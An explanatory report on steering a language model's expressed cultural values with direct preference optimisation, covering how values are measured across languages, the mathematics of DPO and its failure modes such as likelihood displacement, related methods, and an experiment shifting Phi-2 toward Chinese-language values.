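# Steering the expressed values of a language model toward another culture with direct preference optimisation

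## What it means for a language model to express a culture's values

Steering the expressed values of a language model toward another culture means training the model further so that its answers to moral and social questions resemble those usual in that culture. A language model is a program that produces text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one, and people ask them about marriage, religion, migration and what children owe their parents. The values expressed in the answers depend on the text the model learned from, the training its developer added later and sometimes the language of the question. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a training method that can change which values the model expresses. It uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as preferred and one as rejected, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.

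### From probabilities to answers

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

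Here $\pi$ stands for the model and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer already written.

A model assigns probabilities to an enormous number of possible answers to "Should we stop immigration?" rather than storing a single one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the answer opens with "Yes" 10% of the time, "No" 30% and "Immigration" 60%, and that the last opening usually leads to a discussion of both sides. Most users then see that discussion. Changing the model's values here means moving probability from some of these answers to others. The language of the question is part of $x$, and the formula does not require the probabilities to match between a Chinese question and its English translation, so any agreement between them comes from training.

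That training usually has three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and many opinions. The resulting model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions. Developers collect instructions with example responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. The examples can carry values even when nobody chose them for that purpose. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model separately on two datasets intended to teach instruction-following. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training.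 After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written task instructions, that probability rose by only 0.01, and the model became somewhat more supportive of immigration (0.15).

Preference tuning comes last. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a question with a chosen answer and a rejected one. The older method first trains a separate reward model to score answers as human judges would, then tunes the language model to earn high scores while staying close to its original behaviour. DPO skips the reward model and tunes the language model directly on the pairs, using a formula derived in the next section. With both methods, the model learns from the differences between chosen and rejected answers, so a pair that differs only in politeness teaches it politeness.

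### Values, value-laden questions and stances

In this report, a language model's "expressed values" are the positions it takes in its answers to value-laden questions. Research in this field mostly sets aside whether a model can hold values as a person does. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question, and it identifies values from the responses alone. Its opening example is a student who wants career advice. The reply has to give some weight to money, fulfilment and the family's expectations, and the text shows how much each one counts.

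A question is value-laden if answering it requires a judgement of what is good or right, not only facts. Bhatia and colleagues contrast "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" with "What is the current immigration rate?". If a model gets the rate wrong, it can be corrected using official statistics, which may also be relevant to the first question but can't settle it.

There is no sharp line between questions that depend on values and questions that don't. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) sorted a large pool of questions to build a dataset on Asian cultures. They used a middle category for questions where the value position is already fixed and only the wording is open, and they kept only the questions where values or social norms decide the central judgement. Even with a carefully calibrated prompt, their automatic classifier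 reached an F1 score of 0.82 against human labels, where 1 is perfect.

A stance is the explicit position of one answer on a topic: support, neutral or oppose. Bhatia and colleagues build their measure of a model's values out of stances. For a topic $T$ they take many questions $x$, sample several answers $y$ to each, estimate the probability that each answer has stance $s$, and average:

$$v_\theta(T) = \Big( \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\,[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,] \Big)_{s \,\in\, \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}}$$

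The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The three numbers add up to one, say 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for a model that takes neither side in most of its answers. They are easy to compute and to track during training, but they are coarse because they ignore the reasons behind an answer. One answer may oppose closing the border because the economy needs workers and another because refugees have a claim to shelter, yet both get the same label. Yao and colleagues object that the same judgement can follow from different values.

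### One model, two languages

Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, put value-laden questions to 15 models across 25 languages and machine-translated the answers into English to compare them. One question was whether to get vaccinated "with the experimental product" or to hold off for now. In English, ChatGPT declined to give personal medical advice and referred the user to a healthcare professional. In Chinese, it called vaccination very important and recommended that anyone eligible get vaccinated as soon as possible and consult a doctor if in doubt. Cahyawijaya and colleagues describe the contrast as one between freedom of choice and social responsibility.

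The labels fit only on a generous reading. The English answer says nothing about freedom, though it does refuse to make a recommendation. The Chinese answer doesn't mention other people, and the reason it gives is that vaccines prevent disease. It also ignores the word "experimental", which may have been lost when the question was translated. Even with these doubts, the same model was neutral in English and supportive in Chinese.

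Researchers disagree about how common such differences are. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that the answers of OpenAI's GPT were more "interdependent" (centred on the group) in Chinese and more "independent" in English. In an example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT had to recommend one of two insurance slogans, and leaned toward the one about "your family's future" in Chinese and the one about "your future" in English. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, repeated the main tasks with eight models and found no overall effect of the prompt's language. They used 30 to 60 items per task, compared with 4 to 12 for most tasks in the original study. Language affected some models on some tasks, but with no consistent pattern. The replication was not exact, because Lu and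 colleagues had not released their test items and Sun and Wang had to write new ones. Sun and Wang also made the models justify each rating, which could itself change the ratings.

Later evidence is mixed. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared models' value profiles across questionnaire languages and reports correlations of at least 0.954. That is strong evidence that the overall ranking of values stays stable, though a model could still reverse its position on a single topic, or all its scores could move together. Other results show large gaps in particular models. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote dilemmas around twelve Chinese social values, including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law, and scored how far each model endorsed the action that upholds the value. Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model, scored 89 in both Chinese and English. Mistral-7B,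 trained mainly on English, scored 88.06 in English but only 63.55 in Chinese. It therefore supported Chinese values less in Chinese, the opposite of what one might expect, though weak Chinese may explain part of the gap. Anyone who wants to steer a model has to measure its gap between languages first, because neither the size nor the direction is safe to assume.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

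People may call a model's answer "Japanese" or "Egyptian" because of the language it is written in, what the model knows, the role the model is playing, or the judgement it makes. In practice, an answer can be Japanese in one of these ways and not in the others.

Language is the most superficial part of expressing a culture. A model can write flawless Indonesian and still answer "George Washington" when asked who the first president was. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions whose right answer depends on the country, with the language of the question as the only clue to which country was meant. The models gave the American answer in 50% of responses to non-English questions, compared with the 26% expected from coincidental overlap between countries' facts.

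A language model may have knowledge of a culture without using it in an answer. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is and got "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, they got "green", which is correct there. Similarly, a model may be able to predict how Egyptians would answer a survey without using that knowledge in its own answers.

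A user can also ask for role-play by writing "Answer as if you are from Egypt", and the model will answer in that character for as long as the instruction stands. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested role-play separately from prediction and from a change of language alone. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, role-play brought GPT-5.4's answers 0.031 closer to those of real survey respondents, and prediction brought them 0.073 closer. Changing only the language brought them no closer (−0.005), although it changed many answers. A model can thus forecast a population's views better than it imitates them, and it can do both without any change in its unprompted answers.

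The subject here is the default value judgement, which a model makes when nobody has named a country or assigned it a role. For example, someone might describe the marriage their parents have arranged and ask, "What should I do?" *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested three leading models on ten dilemmas like this, in several languages, with and without a stated country. On a five-point scale, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries, and arranged marriage showed one of the widest gaps. This figure is rough, because the two other language models that scored the advice agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575), and a rating of advice is not quite the same as a national average on a survey item. But the setting is appropriate, since few people state their nationality before asking for help.

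### Borrowed maps of human values

To describe which of a model's expressed values changed, researchers use categories developed to study people. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. They form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. According to i2Insights' *Understanding values*, the first five in this list mainly govern how people pursue their own interests, and the other five how they relate to the interests of others.

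Geert Hofstede's scheme describes national cultures on six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), uncertainty avoidance, individualism against collectivism, masculinity against femininity, long-term against short-term orientation, and indulgence against restraint. A country's score is a poor guide to any one citizen's values. Applied to language models, the scheme can show a real shift in expressed values that is limited to a few dimensions. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), GPT's English and Chinese output differed significantly only on uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation.

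The World Values Survey (WVS) is a repeated international survey that asks people about religion, family, work, politics and other topics. Its seventh wave collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condense the survey into a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. English-speaking countries form their own cluster on the map. For work on language models, the raw answers matter at least as much as the map because they give the share of a population that chose each option.

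### The task

Call the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its source values are the stances it expresses by default, before the new training. Someone then picks target values $v^*(T)$ for a range of topics. The task is to find a new model $\pi_\theta$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$v_\theta(T) \approx v^*(T) \quad \text{for every value-laden topic } T$$

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \quad \text{for every question } x \text{ that is not value-laden}$$

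The questions that test the first condition mention no country and assign no role, so a model that expresses the culture's values only when asked to does not meet it. The second condition is harder to meet because the same parameters produce the model's arithmetic, grammar and opinions. After steering toward Chinese values, a model should still reply in English to an English question, give the correct immigration rate, and be able to report what Americans think.

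Neither condition specifies where $v^*$ comes from. Yao and colleagues define cultural value alignment as matching the distribution of judgements within a community, which requires evidence from its members. The DPO experiment by Cahyawijaya and colleagues took its target from answers that other models gave in Chinese. Such answers are far easier to collect, but it is unclear whether answers in a language reflect the values of the culture. Even a perfect survey would not settle $v^*$, because members of a culture disagree. If 60% of a population supports something and 40% opposes it, $v^*$ could require the model to support it in six answers out of ten, support it in every answer, or present both views every time.

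## How direct preference optimisation changes a model's answers

Each preference pair consists of a question $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ that expresses the target values, and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). For "Should I take the job abroad?", the chosen answer might put the parents' need for help first, while the rejected answer puts the user's career first. Training has to move probability from career-first answers to parents-first answers.

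*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method of preference tuning. DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF but uses algebra to eliminate the reward model. This algebra also explains DPO's main weaknesses.

### From preferences to rewards

The starting point is a model of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a number $r(x,y)$, the reward, and turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

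$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "wins against", and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both rewards does not change it.

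The Bradley-Terry model's assumption that each answer has a single reward is stronger than it looks. Say 60% of judges prefer staying near one's parents to moving abroad, and 60% prefer moving abroad to a compromise such as leaving for a single year. The model then requires 69% to prefer staying to the compromise, because the two reward gaps have to add up. A real population might split 60–40 on that question too, or even prefer the compromise. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no set of rewards can fit such preferences exactly and that a larger model doesn't help, since the error comes from the form of the equation. The error seems likely to matter for values, where judges disagree for good reasons, though a dataset with only two answers per question doesn't test whether the gaps add up.

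### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Given a reward, the obvious plan is to make high-reward answers as probable as possible. Taken literally, that would put all the probability on one answer per question, and it would trust the reward even for strange texts that no judge ever compared. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the frozen copy of the starting model:

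$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the new model $\pi$ produces. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over those answers. All logarithms here are natural. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every answer, and it grows when $\pi$ often gives answers that are rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalised.

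This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution $\pi^*$ by

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for $r$ and putting the result into the objective turns it into

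$$-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only for identical distributions, so the best model is $\pi^*$. It gives each answer a probability proportional to the answer's old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$.

### Multiplying the starting odds

Take a question that a model answers in an individualist way with probability 0.9 and in a communal way with probability 0.1, and treat these as the only two answers. Let the communal answer have the higher reward, by a gap of 1. Dividing the solution for one answer by the solution for the other removes $Z(x)$ and leaves the odds:

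$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{communal})}{\pi^*(\text{individualist})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ the multiplier is $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The odds of the communal answer rise from 0.11 to 0.82, a probability of about 0.45, so the model still gives the individualist answer slightly more often. With $\beta = 0.25$ and the same judges' preferences, the multiplier is $e^4 \approx 54.6$, and the probability of the communal answer rises to about 0.86. The table adds two more values of $\beta$ and a model that starts out more one-sided.

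| β | Multiplier | Communal answer, starting from 0.10 | Communal answer, starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 0.996 |

Direct preference optimisation multiplies the model's starting odds of giving one answer over another. An answer that starts with almost no probability needs an enormous multiplier before users see it. The same reward gap and the same $\beta$ can therefore reverse a model's position on one topic and barely change it on another, depending on how strongly the model favoured one answer before training.

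The reward gap also has a meaning in terms of people. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write the same solution with $\alpha$, the share of judges who prefer the chosen answer:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

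For the population that splits 60–40, $\alpha = 0.6$. If the communal answer again starts at a probability of 0.1, it ends at 0.20 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and at 0.87 when $\beta$ is 0.1. It ends at 0.6 only when $\beta$ is about 0.156, and a topic with different starting odds would need a different value. So DPO does not, in general, reproduce a population's division of opinion, even when the data record it accurately.

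If every judge prefers the communal answer, $\alpha$ is 1 and the formula gives infinite odds. This can easily happen in value tuning, because whoever builds the dataset can mark the target-culture answer as chosen every time. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the implied reward gap then grows toward infinity and the penalty for moving away from the reference model loses its effect. The end points in the table no longer apply, and how far the model moves depends on when training stops.

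### Getting rid of the reward

So far the solution requires a known reward, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same question. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and the probability that judges prefer $y_w$ now contains nothing except the probabilities that two language models give to two texts. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ until the observed choices become as probable as possible. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

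$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\,\Delta_\theta)\big], \qquad \Delta_\theta = \rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)$$

$$\rho_\theta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs. The log-ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ compares an answer's current probability with its probability in the frozen copy. It is zero at the start of training, positive if the answer has become more probable and negative if it has become less probable.

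Suppose that partway through training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as it was before training, the rejected answer is about a twentieth as probable, and $\Delta_\theta$ is 5. Before training, $\Delta_\theta$ is 0 and the loss is 0.693 for any $\beta$. The same change in the model lowers the loss for this pair by about a third with $\beta = 0.1$, to $-\log\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$, but by less than 4% with $\beta = 0.01$, to $-\log\sigma(0.05) \approx 0.668$.

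The formula does not account for how strongly a judge preferred one answer to the other. A pair that sets duty to parents against personal freedom counts the same as a pair that differs slightly in tone. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) subtracts a required margin inside $\sigma$. The margin is larger for pairs with a larger difference in quality, so the model has to separate those pairs further. This method requires a numerical score for how far apart two answers are, which is harder to assign for values than for, say, toxicity.

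### Why a low β keeps pushing

Training software lowers the loss by computing its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the loss fastest, and stepping the opposite way. For DPO the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

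The term in the large bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta)$ weights each pair. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, so pairs the model already orders well have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can cause the model to degenerate.

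In the example above, where $\Delta_\theta$ is 5, the weight drops to 0.38 at $\beta = 0.1$ but only to 0.49 at $\beta = 0.01$. For the weight to fall to 0.1, $\Delta_\theta$ has to reach about 22 at the higher setting and about 220 at the lower one. Training with a low $\beta$ therefore keeps increasing $\Delta_\theta$ well past the point where a higher $\beta$ would have slowed it. The $\beta$ in front of the expression also makes each raw gradient smaller, but common optimisers, including the RMSprop that Rafailov and colleagues used, rescale gradients by their recent size, which largely cancels a constant factor. They used $\beta = 0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts.

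The preference labels determine whether DPO ever stops shifting a model's answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer truly wins more often than the current model implies, and lowers it if it wins less often. With labels that split 60–40, the shift stops once the model implies the same split. If the labels always favour the communal answer, training keeps shifting the model toward it, because the win rate the model implies never reaches 100%.

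DPO can keep pushing a model toward the chosen answer without ever making it more probable than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on a public dataset of human preferences and followed the pairs in which the reference model gave the rejected answer more probability than the chosen one. When the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, DPO had reversed fewer than 10% of these pairs. They also showed that reversing a pair requires its loss to fall to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ or below, where $c$ is the logarithm of the rejected answer's starting advantage. For the 0.9 and 0.1 example with $\beta = 0.1$, this threshold is 0.589, which is easy to reach. If a long rejected answer starts with an advantage of 50 log units, the threshold drops to 0.007 for the same $\beta$.

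This result is discouraging for value tuning, where the rejected answer is often exactly what the model would have said. But it concerns only two particular texts, while the chance that a model takes a given stance is the total probability of thousands of possible wordings. So a model could take the communal side more often without ever ranking a particular communal essay above a particular individualist one.

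### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a loss of 0.474 at $\beta = 0.1$, and so do −10 and −15, although in the second case the chosen answer has become 22,000 times less probable. Wills and colleagues state formally that perfect success at DPO's task means only that the chosen answer has gained relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The chosen answer may still be less probable than the rejected one, and its probability may not have risen.

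The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so if the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must become more likely. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows for a simplified case that some of the models that minimise the DPO loss give almost no probability to any chosen answer and nearly all of it to texts that are not in the training data.

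Real training runs drift in this direction. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, an even smaller model, and measured changes in log-probability. Rejected answers fell by 26.35, as intended, but chosen answers fell by 11.90 and unrelated answers by 27.55. The output that was already most probable rose by 5.85. A fall of 11.90 makes a whole answer almost 150,000 times less probable, but over 100 tokens this is a drop of only about 11% per token. Even so, training is meant to make chosen answers more probable. Mouiche and Bahi attribute the drift to continued pressure on rejected answers that are already very improbable. Pushing them down further gains little, and the probability shifts to the output that was already most probable.

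Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this phenomenon most clearly in *Unintentional Unalignment*, where they call it likelihood displacement. Their test is unusually close to value tuning because the model has to agree or disagree with statements in a single token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one statement at a time. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but the lost probability went to variants such as "yes", which is harmless. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most, so the model moved toward the opposite opinion while the loss went down.

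Razin and colleagues explain the displacement by how a model represents tokens. The model has a vector for each token, and a DPO step moves its internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, and the subtraction removes what they share. What remains may have little to do with disagreeing and may even point toward "Yes". For longer answers, the researchers use the model's internal activity to score how similar the two answers in each pair are, and pairs with high scores cause most of the displacement. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety test instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the most similar pairs prevented this drop.

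In value tuning the failure could look like the following invented case, for the question about the job abroad.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The communal answer in the pair (chosen) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| The individualist answer in the pair (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Other individualist answers | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Answers that take no side | 0.05 | 0.249 |

The log-ratios are −0.69 and −5.70, the difference is 5.01, and the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ is again 0.474. By that measure, this run went as well as the one in which the communal answer became seven times more probable. But the communal answer is now half as frequent as before, the model still expresses the individualist position in different wording, and a quarter of its replies are now evasive. Someone who counted only individualist answers would see a drop from 85% to 70% and might report that the model had become more communal.

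### DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found this problem in two mid-sized models, Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B. After ordinary DPO, the average probability of both chosen and rejected answers had fallen, on test questions as well as on the training data. They attribute the fall to pairs whose answers are too similar, because lowering the probability of one answer then necessarily lowers that of the other. In one example from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the chosen and rejected answers are both "Female."

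Their remedy is to weaken the rejected answer's term by a factor $f(\lambda)$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(y_w) - f(\lambda)\,\beta\,\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The factor can stay fixed or change during training. DPO gives the same loss for log-ratios of +2 and −3 as for −10 and −15. With $f = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first pair gives a loss of 0.486 and the second gives 0.533, so the pair in which both answers became less likely now has the higher loss.

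Yang and colleagues also compared a single training step under the two losses. The benefit to the chosen answer depends on whether the gradients of the two answers point in similar directions, so that lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other. The gradients were similar in this way for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. The margin between chosen and rejected answers is smaller than under DPO and narrows further as $f$ shrinks, so they recommend values close to 1. With $f = 0.95$, Llama's perplexity on the chosen test answers was 4.475, against 18.996 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so the typical probability of a token in the chosen answers was roughly 22% rather than 5%.

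Gains in answer quality were smaller and less consistent. On MT-Bench, a test in which another language model grades conversations out of 10, Llama scored 6.513 after DPO, 6.444 with $f = 0.95$, 6.738 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.118 with $f = 0.5$. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and the uneven pattern suggests that the scores are quite noisy.

DPO-Shift may also not work in every setting. In Mouiche and Bahi's runs it hardly helped, and chosen answers still fell by 10.60. They trained a much smaller model for five or six passes over the data, whereas Yang and colleagues made one pass, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Mouiche and Bahi's own method weakens the term for the rejected answer only once that answer has become very improbable. With this method, chosen answers rose by 1.2 to 1.3.

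None of these experiments used pairs that differ in cultural values. Such pairs might be safer than "No" against "Never", because the two answers recommend different things. But the answers might also share most of their sentences and differ in only one clause of advice. Yang and colleagues suggest that if the gradients of most pairs pointed in opposing directions, a factor above 1 could improve both the margin and the chosen answer's probability. When they tried 1.05 on ordinary data, however, Llama soon produced unreadable text. The gradient comparison needs only the starting model, so researchers can check a set of value pairs before training.

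### PPO and SimPO

Two other methods often appear beside DPO. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. It maximises the same reward minus the same penalty, but it keeps the separate reward model and learns from answers that the language model writes during training. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that it clips each update to keep the model near its previous version, and that it needs a further model, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. All this costs memory and computation. In return, if probability starts flowing to evasive answers, the model will write some of them and the reward model will score them, whereas DPO's loss covers only the answers in its dataset. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed, goes the other way and drops even the reference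 model. Its reward is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token, and the chosen answer's reward has to exceed the rejected one's by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The loss compares the answers' current probabilities, so a chosen answer that starts out much less probable than the rejected one has to catch up with it, and becoming more probable than it was before training is not enough. The loss also has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point, so Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data for that. SimPO's $\beta$, which they set between 2.0 and 2.5, only scales the reward and is not comparable with DPO's $\beta$.

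## An experiment that moved the model Phi-2 from English-language to Chinese-language values

Cahyawijaya and colleagues used DPO to train Phi-2, a small model that Microsoft had trained on English text, to prefer answers that other models gave in Chinese over answers those models gave in English. Each pair of answers was meant to differ in cultural values. By their measure, Phi-2 started out close to models prompted in English and ended up closer to models prompted in Chinese.

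The experiment takes up two pages of an appendix. The paper is mainly about UniVaR (Universal Value Representation), a value embedding used as a measuring tool, and the DPO run was included to demonstrate it. In the first version of the paper, from April 2024, Cahyawijaya and colleagues still described value transfer between models as ongoing work. This partly explains why the run lacks checks that a study of DPO itself would need.

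### The pairs and the training settings

The questions came from ValuePrism, a dataset of 31,000 human-written situations, each with the values that bear on it and an explanation. The researchers had another language model, Mixtral 8x7B, turn the situations into questions. One published example begins "Should I laugh at my friend's joke even if it's not that funny".

Two models supplied the answers. ChatGLM 6B is a Chinese and English model, and SeaLLM 7B is a model for Southeast Asian languages that can also answer in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was always the chosen one and the English answer always the rejected one. No person judged which was better, and Cahyawijaya and colleagues report no check that the two answers disagreed about anything. If both gave the same advice, the pair could teach Phi-2 only how the answers differed in wording, length or tone. (The next section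 covers other ways to build pairs.)

One sentence in the appendix describes the aim as steering "from Chinese language values to English", which is almost certainly a slip. The same sentence gives the Chinese answers as the preferred ones, and the figure's heading, the distances and the discussion of the sample answers all indicate a shift from English to Chinese.

The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.01, a tenth of Rafailov and colleagues' default, and the learning rate to $10^{-7}$. They kept 20% of the data for testing. With a $\beta$ this low and labels that always favour one side, how far Phi-2 moved depended heavily on when the researchers stopped training. They published answers from 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 training steps, but not the number of pairs or the batch size, so readers cannot work out how often Phi-2 was trained on each pair.

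### How UniVaR turns answers into positions

An embedding converts a text into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Ordinary text embeddings put texts on the same subject close together. UniVaR is supposed to put answers close together if they express similar values, whatever the subject, so that averaging the points of a model's answers gives a position for the whole model.

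To train UniVaR, Cahyawijaya and colleagues collected 87 values from sources such as the World Values Survey and the schemes of Schwartz and Hofstede. For each value, they asked GPT-4 for 50 scenarios that would bring out personal and regional differences without naming a region, and Mixtral turned the scenarios into questions. A manual check left 4,296 questions, and four paraphrases of each brought the total to 21,480. The 15 models then answered in up to 25 languages, and translation software put everything into English so that UniVaR could not simply recognise the language. This produced about a million question-answer pairs. Eight of the models supplied the training data, and the other seven were for testing.

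The reasoning behind the training starts from an assumption about what determines a model's answers. The parameters $\theta$ are taken to be some function of two factors:

$$\theta = \phi(\vartheta_{\text{value}},\, \vartheta_{\text{other}})$$

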